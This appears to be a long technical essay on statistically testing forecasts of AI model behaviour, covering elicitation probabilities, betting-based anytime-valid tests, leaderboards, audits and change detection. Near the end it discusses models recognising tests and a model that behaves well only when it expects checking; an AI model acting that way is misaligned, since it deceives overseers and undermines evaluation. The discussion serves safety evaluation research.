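They rely on the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that produces a refusal today might produce dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. In their data, it approximately follows

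−ln Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

for large n, where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest queries in the sample.

Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in 10,000, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 1 in 1,000. Then −ln Q falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9, when n grows tenfold. If it falls by another quarter at each of the next two steps, it reaches 3.9 for the riskiest query in 100,000, which corresponds to an elicitation probability of about 2%. A developer who tested only 1,000 queries, once each, would probably have seen no failures.

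One study used a language model to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used small sets of queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in larger sets. When 900 queries were used to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Their baseline fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries in the small set instead of only the riskiest ten. Across all the set sizes they tried, it underestimated the highest elicitation probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

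Forecasters of rare events may wait years for an outcome. Grading elicitation probabilities also avoids this problem, because every large set of queries has a highest elicitation probability, so every forecast receives a grade. However, the many forecasts concern only 19 substances and a few related models, so they provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated forecasts would. Jones and colleagues also drew the small and large query sets from the same source, so they didn't test what happens when real users ask different questions from those in the sample. This difference is a main source of uncertainty in predicting how a new release will behave.

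### Anytime-valid tests of the models themselves

In 2026 several groups applied testing by betting to AI evaluation, which lets testers stop as soon as the results are clear. The null hypotheses in this work are about a model's performance, not a forecaster's skill at predicting it.

| Method | Null hypothesis | What counts as an observation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a model's error rate | The model's average error has a particular value | One graded answer |
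| Searching for weaknesses | The model performs well enough on every sizeable group of cases | One graded case |
| Ranking models | One model doesn't beat another by more than a set margin | One run of a benchmark |
| Testing a forecaster | The forecaster's expected score is no better than the baseline's | One forecast and its outcome |

*CELEUS* (2026) estimates a model's average error on a fixed set of questions without grading every answer. For each possible value of the average, a bettor bets against that value, and the running interval contains the values that no bettor has yet refuted. The method starts with a guess at every grade, for example from a smaller AI model. After each real grade, it adds a correction equal to the error in the guess divided by the probability of picking that question. The corrected estimate is right on average however bad the guesses are, but bad guesses make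 the interval narrow more slowly. In experiments, the method needed 54–62% fewer graded answers than its competitors. The guesses are a kind of forecast, but the method doesn't test whether they beat a baseline. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also studies how soon betting methods can stop.

An auditor who looks for weaknesses chooses each case based on earlier results, which rules out most standard tests. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, let her bet that the model falls below a required accuracy on whichever group of cases she chooses next. They tried this on an AI system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. They required 83% accuracy, and the system's accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. Suppose the auditor finds the category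 with 58% accuracy and bets as if it were 63%. Her wealth is multiplied by 0.37/0.17 = 2.18 after each error and by 0.63/0.83 = 0.76 after each correct answer, so she needs about 18 cases to reach 20 times her starting wealth. In their simulations, an auditor who knew where the weakness was needed 15 to 25 cases.

This auditor resembles a forecaster because she makes money only if she predicts where the model will fail. But her wealth also depends on whether the model has weaknesses to find. Zhou and colleagues therefore test a second null hypothesis, that her strategy will find a weakness within a set number of cases. Rejecting it means the model has passed this audit. In their experiments, unskilled auditors often passed flawed models, so a pass is weak evidence that a model is sound unless the auditor is known to be good.

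Rankings of AI models can change by luck because a model's answers vary between runs. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, ran ten models repeatedly on several benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 9 of the 20 single-run rankings differed from the ranking over 20 runs. Their method publishes a comparison only when a bettor has enough evidence that one model's average is higher. Questions that may depend on each other, such as those in one dialogue, are grouped, and the bettor stakes money on each group in proportion to its size. With arbitrary stakes, the bettor could get rich by backing a model only on the questions where it happens to be better, as with the forecaster who leads every seventh day. On GSM8K, two runs settled 41 of the 45 comparisons.

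An evaluator could use such a comparison to grade a forecaster. If a developer gives an 80% chance that its next model will beat the current one on a benchmark, the comparison can establish whether it did. This may need thousands of answers, but it resolves only one forecast.

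## How could evaluators keep a running verdict across model releases?

The betting tests that researchers have applied to AI models reset the bettor's wealth to 1 for each new question about a model. To judge a forecaster, an evaluator has to carry that wealth over from one release to the next. The procedure proposed below combines established results. Theorems guarantee its false-alarm rate, but evaluators would have to try it on real releases to learn whether it is practical.

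### The procedure

Suppose a forecaster predicts how often a developer's next model will misbehave in each of twenty categories. The baseline forecast is that each rate will be the same as the previous model's. The null hypothesis is that the forecaster's expected average score is no better than the baseline's at any release.

1. Before the release, the evaluator writes down the categories and their weights, the baseline, the scoring rule, the weeks in which she will measure behaviour, and the exact version and instructions of the AI grader that labels the replies. She also fixes λ, the largest share of his wealth that the bettor can lose, between 0 and 1.
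2. The forecaster deposits her forecasts with a custodian before anyone has seen the outcomes.
3. After the measurement weeks, the grader labels the replies. The evaluator works out a score difference between −1 and 1 for each category, positive if the forecaster did better than the baseline, and takes the weighted average, D.
4. The evaluator multiplies the bettor's wealth, which started at 1, by 1 + λD.
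5. She publishes D and the new wealth, whether it rose or fell. Once the wealth has reached 20, she rejects the null hypothesis.

Averaging is necessary because twenty behaviours of one model may share a cause. Under the null hypothesis, the expected value of D is at most 0 given everything known before the outcomes, so the expected value of 1 + λD is at most 1. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

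If λ is 0.5 and the first four releases give values of 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.4 for D, the wealth starts at 1 and moves to 1.15, 1.21, 1.09 and then 1.30. An evaluator who left out the third release would report 1.45.

The evaluator should preferably keep λ constant, because this also makes the test valid for the weak null, which concerns the forecaster's average lead. If she can't settle on one value, she can split the money among several pots, each with its own constant λ.

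### A scale on which a lead shows

The scoring rule has to produce differences large enough to bet on. With the logarithmic score that OpenAI used for GPT-5.4, the simulation's largest lead in any category was about 0.001. If the simulation had that lead in every category at every release, a bettor with λ = 0.5 would need more than 6,000 releases to reach 20.

One alternative is to measure errors in powers of ten and cap them at 1. A forecast that is off by a factor of 2 then has an error of 0.30, and any forecast that is off by a factor of 10 or more has an error of 1. With the cap, the score no longer always rewards a forecaster for stating her true belief. Choe and Ramdas accept the same drawback when they cap the logarithmic score, and point out that the test remains valid. On this scale, the simulation would have trailed the previous rates by an average of 0.002 in the seven GPT-5.4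 categories listed earlier. That figure isn't a test, since it uses a score chosen after the outcomes were known. Even a perfect forecaster would have led by only 0.34 in those categories, because nobody can beat the previous rates by much if models hardly change from one release to the next.

The forecaster could instead give probabilities for yes/no events, such as whether each rate will rise. Suppose she again says 80% each time against a baseline of 50%, so the Brier score difference, D, is 0.21 after a hit and −0.39 after a miss. With λ = 1, even a forecaster who was always right would need 16 releases. But the evaluator knows from the forecasts that D can't fall below −0.39, so the evaluator can raise λ to 1/0.39 = 2.56 without putting the bettor in debt. Choe and Ramdas allow limits to change from round to round like this, as long as the evaluator can calculate them before the outcome.

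At this maximum stake, each release with twenty categories multiplies the bettor's wealth by the number of hits divided by 13. If the forecaster is right 80% of the time and the categories are independent, the bettor needs about 15 releases for his wealth to reach 20. If all twenty categories share one cause, the maximum stake would lose him everything the first time the forecaster is wrong, and with the best stake he needs about 55 releases to reach 20.

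### How many releases it takes

With λ no higher than 1, each release can at most double the wealth, so reaching 20 takes at least five releases. The table gives the number of releases needed if D is the same every time.

| D at every release | Releases with λ = 0.5 | Releases with λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62 | 35 |
| 0.3 | 22 | 13 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 7 |
| 1.0 | 8 | 5 |

Real results vary, which lengthens the wait, especially when the stake λ is large. If D alternates between 0.9 and −0.3, it still averages 0.3, but the wait rises from 22 to about 29 releases with λ = 0.5 and from 13 to about 22 with λ = 0.9.

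OpenAI released six models (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6) within about a year. At that rate, 22 releases would take nearly four years. An evaluator who included five developers with similar schedules would need only about nine months, although many of the releases would overlap. But her verdict would then be about forecasting AI models in general, and the forecaster might be good at predicting only one company's models.

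### Bold predictions

A bettor can win faster on events to which the baseline assigns a low probability. Clerico, Wegel and colleagues (2026), in *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing*, write such a bet in terms of the probability a on which the bettor acts. If the baseline's probability is p, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by a/p when the event happens and by (1 − a)/(1 − p) when it doesn't. Suppose the baseline gives a 5% chance that the next model will lie about its tools at least three times as often as the current one. A bettor who acts as if this were certain multiplies his wealth by 20 if it happens, which is enough to reject the baseline after a single release.

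A bettor who stakes everything on an event with a 5% baseline chance loses it all 19 times out of 20 if the baseline is right, and 70% of the time even if the forecaster knows better and the true chance is 30%. If he instead puts 30% of his wealth on the event and 70% against it, at the baseline's odds, he multiplies his wealth by 6 if the event happens and by 0.74 if it doesn't. He needs about ten predictions of this kind to reach 20 times his starting wealth, and in most of them the event won't happen.

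These winnings are evidence that the event has more than a 5% chance, but they don't show that the forecaster has the better Brier score. For that, the chance would have to be above 17.5%, halfway between the two forecasts. At odds based on 17.5%, he can win at most 5.7 times his stake, and the wait grows to about 64 predictions.

Averaging also shrinks the gain from a successful bold prediction. If one of twenty categories multiplies the stake by 20 and the rest leave it unchanged, the average multiplier is only 1.95. An evaluator who wants to reward boldness could keep a separate pot for one event per release, which the forecaster must name beforehand, and report the average of the two pots.

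### What may change between releases

The forecaster may improve her method at any time. Choe and Ramdas let forecasters use earlier outcomes, their rivals' past forecasts and any other information available at the time. The verdict therefore applies to her forecasting procedure, including its revisions. If wealth reaches 20 after 22 releases, most of it may have come from versions of the method she has since abandoned. After a major revision, the evaluator could open a second account that starts at 1 to test the new version on its own. The evaluator must decide beforehand which account to quote.

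The evaluator may change the rules too, as long as she does so before the outcomes they apply to. Ramdas and colleagues describe a bettor who can stop, continue or switch to a different experiment on the next round. They trace the idea to the statistician George Barnard, who in 1947 wanted statistics to fit the way scientists work, considering after each batch of data whether to go on and what to change. A new grader or scoring rule doesn't raise the false-alarm rate, but frequent changes make the verdict harder to interpret, because the null hypothesis then covers several definitions of a good forecast.

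Skipping a release keeps the test valid only if the decision comes before the outcomes. Choe and Ramdas prove that their test still works on a part of the record chosen this way, for example only the days after a market crash. An evaluator could include only models that the developer trained from scratch, and her verdict would apply only to such models. If a forecaster can withdraw releases after seeing the outcomes, she can pass the test with no skill. Suppose D is 0.3 or −0.3 with equal probability, and she withdraws every release where it is −0.3. A bettor with λ = 0.5 then never loses money, and the bettor's wealth reaches 20 after about 44 releases, counting the withdrawn ones. A forecaster who wants to skip a release can submit the baseline's forecasts, which makes D equal to 0.

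Missing outcomes also need a rule. When OpenAI changed its simulation, it left the GPT-5.5 forecasts ungraded. Under the proposed procedure, the evaluator would grade the deposited forecasts even if the method behind them was outdated. If she can't measure a category, she can give it the lowest possible score difference. This keeps the test valid because it can only understate the bettor's wealth. The rule is harsh, since a release with no measurements would halve his wealth if λ is 0.5, but it removes any temptation to omit unfavourable data.

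The evaluator can add a new category to the average if she does so before the first release it covers. The category has no earlier rate to use as a baseline, so she has to run the new grader on stored conversations with the previous model. Splitting a category can also give its subject more weight in the average. If she split harassment into five categories, for example, a forecaster who predicts harassment well would benefit. To prevent this, she can fix the weights of broad areas first and divide each area's weight among its categories.

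Releases overlap when a second model launches before the outcomes for the first are in. The simplest solution is to collect both sets of forecasts before either set of outcomes and treat the two releases as one, with a single average. Otherwise, the bettor may stake on the second release only money that he can't lose on the first. Suppose he has 10 and λ is 0.5. He risks 5 on the first model, so he is sure of only 5 when the second launches, and he risks 2.5 on that one. If D is 0.4 for the first and −0.2 for the second, he wins 2, loses 0.5 and ends with 11.5. As with other overlapping forecasts, the evaluator must count every open stake as lost when she compares his wealth with 20. Pooling the releases preserves the guarantee for the weak null, but betting on them separately in this way does not, because the bettor no longer risks a constant share.

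### Working to a deadline

A regulator who has to decide by the end of next year can't wait for 22 releases. The Kelly stake, which gives the highest long-run growth rate, can be much too cautious when few outcomes remain. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (Taga, Oymak and Shekhar, 2026) studies how stakes should depend on the time left and the distance to the threshold. They prove that a bettor who is roughly on schedule should mostly keep to the Kelly stake. A bettor who has fallen behind may do better by staking more, and one who is ahead may do better by staking less.

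In one of their examples, the baseline probability is 50%, the true hit rate is 60%, and a bettor with a wealth of 1 has 20 forecasts left. Betting the Kelly stake, 20% of current wealth, on each forecast gives a 0.086% chance of reaching a wealth of 20 within those forecasts. Staking 75% raises the chance to about 13%, because six hits in a row at the start are then enough.

In another example, the bettor is ahead. The baseline says 20%, the true hit rate is 99%, and he has five forecasts left to multiply his wealth by about 55. With the Kelly stake, he reaches that target after three straight hits, but a miss before then would leave him with about 1% of his money and too few forecasts to recover, so his chance of success is 97.0%. If he bets three quarters as much, he keeps 26% after a miss and can still succeed with four hits in five, which raises his chance to 99.9%.

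In practice nobody knows the true hit rate, so Taga and colleagues trained a neural network on 500,000 simulated records to choose between half the estimated Kelly stake, the full Kelly stake and the largest stake allowed. They tested it on six sets of real measurements of humidity and DNA chemistry, with a deadline of 100 observations. The network had the highest chance of rejecting the null hypothesis by the deadline in five of the six sets, and nearly the highest in the other. The test stays valid whichever stake the network chooses, because the choice depends only on earlier outcomes. But any developer's record of releases is far shorter than 100 observations, and the test loses its guarantee for the weak null when the stake changes with the bettor's wealth.

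Clerico and colleagues found that when the baseline and the alternative both state exact probabilities, a deadline-aware bettor's best chance of rejecting the baseline by the deadline equals that of the best test with a fixed sample size. In the running example, where the forecaster says 80% and is right 80% of the time, betting the Kelly stake of 60% gives a 40% chance of reaching 20 within ten forecasts, while the best strategy gives a 64% chance.

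One drawback of the best strategy is that it tends to reject late, because it gains nothing from finishing before the deadline. In the example it can't reject before the eighth forecast, while the Kelly stake has a 21% chance of rejecting by the seventh. For normally distributed data, Clerico and colleagues show that the best strategy never rejects before the last observation. The other drawback is that the outcome is close to all-or-nothing. On the last day of the example, the bettor has either just over 20 or nothing, so a record that narrowly fails can't continue into the following year.

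An evaluator could therefore bet half of the money on reaching the target by the deadline and leave the rest in the open-ended game. The deadline half would have to grow to 40 times its size for the total to reach 20. Its chance of doing so within ten forecasts is about 47%, compared with 40% from Kelly stakes alone. If the deadline half fails, the evaluator can continue the open-ended game with the other half.

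Most evaluators have no strict deadline but would rather know sooner. Clerico and colleagues model this by letting the value of a rejection decay with time. Suppose it falls by half about every seven forecasts. In the running example, their rule then stakes about 80% of wealth instead of 60%, so six straight hits are enough to reject instead of seven. Too much impatience reduces the chance of ever rejecting. In their simulation with normally distributed data, the bettors with the shortest time scales rejected earlier at first, but some of them never rejected, while a more patient bettor was certain to reject eventually. These calculations assume that outcomes keep following the same probabilities, which is doubtful for a series of different AI models. If the assumption is wrong, the false-alarm rate is still controlled, but the gain in speed may disappear.

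### Picking the best of many forecasters

Anytime validity doesn't protect an evaluator who picks the best of many forecasters. Physicists call this problem the look-elsewhere effect. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) explains that a search for a particle of unknown mass tests many possible masses, so the most striking bump in the data overstates the evidence. One search at the Tevatron, a particle collider near Chicago, scanned 5,036 distributions. Repeated looks over time create a separate problem, which the paper calls "look-elsewhen". E-values solve this second problem directly, but the evaluator still has to correct for the number of forecasters compared.

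An evaluator can test a hundred forecasters together by giving each one a bettor who starts with 1 and tracking the bettors' average wealth. The average stays valid even though all the forecasters predict the same outcomes. When it reaches 20, the evaluator can reject the claim that none of the hundred is better than the baseline. If many of them are skilled, this takes hardly longer than it would for a single skilled forecaster. If only one is skilled and the other bettors have lost everything, that forecaster's bettor needs 2,000 to bring the average to 20.

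The same threshold of 2,000 lets the evaluator name an individual forecaster as better than the baseline, since there is at most a 5% chance that even one forecaster who is no better ever reaches it. The wait rises from 22 releases to 55 with D = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, and from 7 to 18 with D = 0.6 and λ = 0.9, so multiplying the number of candidates by 100 makes the wait about two and a half times as long. An evaluator who has reason to expect more from certain forecasters can give them a larger share of the starting money. A forecaster given a tenth of the total would need to reach only 200.

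The average has to include every forecaster who entered. One who drops out keeps the wealth she had when she stopped, even if it is close to zero. The evaluator can reserve places for latecomers, whose wealth counts as 1 until they begin.

What counts as a candidate is less obvious. Grosso and colleagues observe that a result can look striking to the student who ran one search and unremarkable to the head of the experiment, who knows about hundreds of others. They ask researchers to state which search space they corrected for. An evaluator of forecasters should similarly state how many forecasters, baselines and scoring rules she tried.

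A single team can also create many candidates. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) discusses developers who try many settings of an AI system and keep the one with the lowest measured error. That setting may have been lucky, so Farzaneh and Simeone test every setting against a required standard and control errors over the whole set. A forecasting team faces the same problem if it replays past releases with fifty versions of its simulation and picks the best. The team needs no correction if the chosen version starts with a wealth of 1 at the next release, because past luck doesn't help with new outcomes. But it can't claim the wealth this version would have earned on the releases used to pick it.

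### Who should hold the forecasts and set the stakes

If a custodian independent of both the developer and the forecaster records when each file arrives, outsiders don't have to take a team's word for the timing, as they did with OpenAI's April forecasts. If the forecasts are confidential, the forecaster can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. When she later reveals the file, anyone can check that it matches the hash. She could still publish hashes of ten different files and reveal only the one that did best, so the custodian should accept only one file per release.

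The false-alarm rate stays controlled whoever sets the stakes, provided that they haven't seen the outcomes. But a sceptic could prevent a good forecaster from succeeding by staking almost nothing. Agreeing on a constant λ before the first release avoids disputes over the stakes. The evaluator could also let the forecaster set the stakes for a separate pot, since she knows best how confident she is.

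Graders should work without knowing the forecasts, and the developer shouldn't choose which weeks after the launch are measured. Developers can also influence the outcomes, for instance by adjusting a model's standing instructions until its behaviour matches the prediction. The guarantee of Choe and Ramdas holds even if whoever determines the outcomes sees the forecasts first, but the winnings would then be evidence that the developer can make a model match its forecasts rather than that it can foresee what a model will do.

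Keeping the forecasts secret until after the measurement weeks would prevent this, but a developer needs to see them earlier to use them in deciding whether to release. If a forecast then prompts the developer to fix the predicted problem, the forecast will turn out wrong. The forecaster could instead submit two sets. The developer would read the first and make its changes. The second would cover the final version of the model, and the custodian would seal it. Only the second set would count for the bet.

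## What does a good record say once conditions change?

When a forecaster who has beaten the baseline for years faces a new kind of AI model or a financial crisis, her earlier success is still valid evidence. Ramdas and colleagues don't require successive outcomes to be independent or to follow the same distribution, so the false-alarm rate stays within 5% even if the world changes halfway through the record. Without such a requirement linking future outcomes to past ones, the evidence covers only the outcomes observed so far. A bettor who has followed her advice has the same wealth today whether she goes on forecasting well or is wrong about everything from tomorrow.

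Choe and Ramdas therefore distinguish the claim that one forecaster "has done" better from the claim that she "is going to be" better. The first is enough to award the prize in a forecasting competition, but the second requires an assumption about the future, which they leave to whoever relies on the record.

The simplest assumption is that the forecaster's expected lead never changes. An interval for her past average lead is then also an interval for her expected lead tomorrow. A weaker assumption, that her average lead won't fall by too much, is easier to defend. After 320 hits in 400 forecasts, the confidence sequence in the earlier example put her average lead between 0.052 and 0.128 Brier points. If that interval is right, she will stay ahead next year as long as her average lead falls by less than 0.052. The evaluator can't tell from the 400 outcomes whether the fall will be that small,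 and so needs other grounds for believing it. One such ground might be knowing that the 400 events were drawn at random from a pool that also contains next year's.

### A simulated reversal

Choe and Ramdas simulated 10,000 yes/no events whose true probability jumped several times. Two of their forecasters, here called Clara and David, added a lot of random noise to their forecasts. Clara's forecasts centred on 20% and David's on 80% for the first 6,000 events, and then the two swapped.

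Neither forecaster was ahead on average during the first 2,000 events. Clara then took the lead and kept it until about the 6,000th, and the e-process against the weak null that her average lead was never positive grew large. After the swap, her average lead became negative and the e-process fell back below 1. An evaluator who rejected the null at the 6,000th event was correct, because Clara had been ahead. But someone who relied on that result to hire Clara at the 10,000th event would have chosen the worse forecaster.

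The 95% confidence sequence contained the true average lead at every point, through all the changes of sign. Ordinary 95% intervals were narrower, but the chance that at least one of them had missed the true value rose far above 5% and was still rising at the end.

### Bots against professionals

The forecasting website Metaculus holds contests between AI bots and professional forecasters, whom it selects for their track records. It compares the combined forecasts of ten professionals with those of the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. For a yes/no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the average scores for six seasons.

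| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval | Bots' typical probability for what happened, relative to the professionals' |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 89% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 91% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 84% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 99% |
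| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 99.7% |

The last interval is an approximation based on the season's p-value of 93.5%.

The average of the six scores is −9.9, which describes neither the earlier seasons nor the present. A running bet would be even more misleading. Suppose each season had 100 questions and a bettor used the professionals' probabilities to bet at the bots' odds. By the middle of 2025 he would have multiplied his money by about 10²⁵. He would have made almost no further progress in 2026, but his wealth would still look like overwhelming evidence against the bots. Even if the bots now began to lead by 5 points per question, it would take nearly 1,200 questions for him to fall back to his starting wealth. A second bettor who started in January 2026 would have only 4.5 times his starting money, far below the threshold of 20.

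Testing each season separately avoids this problem but wastes evidence. The result for late 2024 was not significant, although the professionals won significantly in the season before and in both seasons after. The two 2026 results don't establish that the bots have caught up either, since their intervals include a lead of about 5 or 6 points for the professionals.

Comparing neighbouring seasons can also miss a gradual change. The difference between spring and summer 2026 has a p-value of 78.4%, and the data are so noisy that it would have had to exceed about 7 points to be significant at the 5% level. The bots could gain 3 points every season for years without any single gain being significant. Professionals held nine of the top ten places in the individual rankings in spring and only six in summer, but individual rankings depend more on luck than team scores do, so this may not be a real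 change.

The record has no score for the second half of 2025, so nobody can tell from it whether the gap closed suddenly or gradually. Results also arrive late. Forecasting for the spring season ended in mid-April, but Metaculus did not publish its analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), until September 2.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar change on another benchmark in July 2026. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. His *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026) called this "probably true at the time" and said that the bots were now close. A published verdict on a forecaster also needs a date, because it can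 be true when written and later become outdated.

### How to notice a change

To find out whether a good forecaster has become worse, a bettor has to bet against her. Suppose she always says 80% and has been right 80% of the time, and he bets as if her hit rate had dropped to 50%. A hit multiplies his wealth by 0.50/0.80 = 0.63 and a miss by 0.50/0.20 = 2.5. If she stays good for 100 forecasts, he typically ends up with about four billionths of his starting money. If her hit rate then drops to 50%, he needs about 100 more forecasts to reach 20 times his starting money. A bettor who started on the day of the change would need about 13. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) gives this loss of capital as the reason one long-running bet isn't enough.

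Nobody knows the day of the change in advance. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, therefore start a new bettor with 1 before every forecast and add up everyone's wealth. If the bet on forecast n multiplies money by Bₙ, the total is

Mₙ = Bₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1), with M₀ = 0.

This total is an example of an e-detector. The evaluator raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold c. While the forecaster is still good, no bet has a positive expected profit, and the evaluator has put in 1 per forecast. The expected total at the alarm is therefore at most the expected number of forecasts until then. Since the total at the alarm is at least c, the expected wait for a false alarm, called the average run length, is at least c forecasts.

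Shin and colleagues also limit the delay after a real change. If the later outcomes are independent and follow one distribution, the average delay is at most

ln c/g + v/g² + 1,

where g is the bettor's growth rate after the change and v is the variance of the logarithm of his factor. The table applies this to the example, for a bettor who knows how far the hit rate has dropped.

| Threshold c | Average wait for a false alarm, at least | Average delay after a drop to 50%, at most | Average delay after a drop to 65%, at most |
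|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 forecasts | 24 forecasts | 86 forecasts |
| 100 | 100 | 31 | 113 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 42 | 151 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 52 | 188 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 10 forecasts to the delay for the large drop and 38 for the small one. If the bettor doesn't know the size of the drop, he can divide his money among bets on several possible sizes, as in the method of mixtures.

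Shin and colleagues tried their method on the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no margin would exceed 80 points, and looked for a rise in the average margin from −1 or less to more than 1. With a threshold of 1,000, the method raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after star player LeBron James returned.

The average run length is a weaker guarantee than the false-alarm rate in earlier sections. A false alarm may be certain eventually, and the average may not show when it will happen. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) gives the example of an alarm that goes off after either one or seven observations, with equal probability. Its average run length is 4, but if it has stayed silent for six observations, it is certain to go off at the seventh, whether or not anything has changed.

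An evaluator can get the stricter guarantee, at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, by giving later bettors less money so that all the starting amounts add up to at most 1. In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) gives the bettor who starts at forecast t an amount of 1/(t(t + 1)). The bettor who starts at forecast 100 then has only 1/10,100 and must multiply it by about 200,000 to bring the total to 20. In the example, this takes about 55 forecasts instead of 13. If the change comes at forecast 1,000, it takes about 75. Shin and colleagues point out that the delay under such schemes typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

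Farran's method monitors calibration for changes. It compares each new PIT, the probability the forecast gave to values at or below the observed one, with all the earlier PITs, and bets that the new ones will rank unusually high, low or near the middle. A forecaster who has always been overconfident to the same degree doesn't set it off. One weakness is that PITs from after a change gradually join the comparison group, so new ones look less and less unusual. In 10,000 simulated data streams, the method detected changes about as reliably as the best existing detectors, but took much longer when the change at first affected only some kinds of cases.

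A simpler approach looks only at a recent window, such as the last 20 forecasts. If the evaluator runs an ordinary 5% test on each new window, she is again testing repeatedly, and Farran warns that a year of daily checks will almost certainly produce a false alarm. A short window can also miss small changes. A drop from 80% to 65% multiplies the bettor's money by only about 3.4 in a typical run of 20 forecasts, so if he discards all older evidence, he may not reach 20 times his starting money for a long time. A longer window would catch the small drop but dilute a sudden large one. Shin and colleagues note that the best length depends on the size of the change, which nobody knows beforehand.

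The evaluator also has to choose what to monitor. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026) proves that if a summary of each observation has the same distribution before and after a change, a test that uses only those summaries is no more likely to raise an alarm than if nothing had changed. Song's example is a study that used Bluetooth to record which of 96 people were near each other each day. A daily count of pairs wouldn't reveal that different pairs had begun to meet. An evaluator who tracks only a forecaster's average lead won't notice if she gets better at predicting coding errors and worse by the same amount at predicting medical ones.

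With AI releases, all these methods are slow because there are few outcomes. Suppose a once-good forecaster now trails the baseline, with the score difference D from the proposed procedure equal to −0.6 at every release. A bettor who backs the baseline with λ = 0.5 multiplies his money by 1.3 each time. If the e-detector starts at the change, it reaches 20 after seven releases, which would take more than a year at OpenAI's recent pace. The false-alarm guarantee at that threshold is also weak. Even if no bettor staked anything, the total would reach 20 at the twentieth release, because the evaluator adds 1 each time.

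### Conditions that nobody can test beforehand

Monitoring can catch a change only after some outcomes have arrived. Some predictions about AI systems concern conditions that nobody can safely test first, such as a model controlling critical equipment when it no longer expects people to check its work. If a forecaster who has beaten the baseline over 30 releases predicts that a model will behave well in those conditions, does her record make this prediction more credible?

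A sceptic can argue that a good record is no evidence of how models will behave in untested conditions. One hypothesis is that they behave there as they do elsewhere, and another is that they behave differently. Both hypotheses assign the same probability to every outcome observed so far. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore always 1, and no bettor can make money by backing one against the other, however long the record becomes. Song's theorem applies here too, because the difference between the hypotheses doesn't appear in the data.

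The sceptic can add that the untested conditions aren't a random sample. Developers can't test them because the stakes or the model's powers are unusual. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all of OpenAI's conventional tests. A model that behaves well only when it expects to be checked could produce the same test results as one that always behaves well.

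Audits have a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues show that, given a large enough budget, passing an audit would prove a model robust if the auditor's search is certain to close in on any failing group of cases. But the group has to make up some minimum share of the cases the auditor can draw from. Conditions that nobody can test have no share, so the theorem gives no guarantee about a model's behaviour in them.

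A defender of the record can reply that every release was once untested. If the forecaster succeeded when developers changed their training methods, when models gained new tools and when new groups of users arrived, her skill can't depend on any one of those things staying the same. Each success is also evidence against the hypothesis that her method would fail at that kind of change. The sceptic can still claim that the method will fail for the first time at the next change, but should have to give a reason.

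An evaluator can put a number on this reply by treating the changes as exchangeable, meaning that every order of successes and failures is equally likely given how many of each there are. The chance that the forecaster succeeds at k changes and then fails at the next is at most 1/(k + 1), because a single failure is equally likely to fall in any of the k + 1 positions. For five changes the limit is 17%, and it takes 19 to bring it down to 5%. Only distinct changes count, so twenty behaviours of one model count once, and several similar releases may not count as a change. Even on the defender's assumption, a record of a few years therefore gives limited assurance.

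The sceptic would reject exchangeability, and the record alone can't show whether it holds. However, evaluators can collect evidence on how quickly a forecaster's skill declines as conditions become less familiar. Before each change, they could rank it by how far it departs from anything in the record, and later compare her lead across the ranks. If D averages 0.30 after small changes and 0.28 after large ones, the defender's case becomes stronger. If it instead drops from 0.30 after small changes to zero after large ones, her record is a poor guide to stranger conditions.

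The little evidence so far suggests that accuracy declines somewhat when conditions change. In OpenAI's study, forecasts based on older public conversations were less accurate than those based on recent private ones, and the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 apparently failed because the simulated environment differed from the real one. Both differences were small compared with the changes that worry the sceptic.

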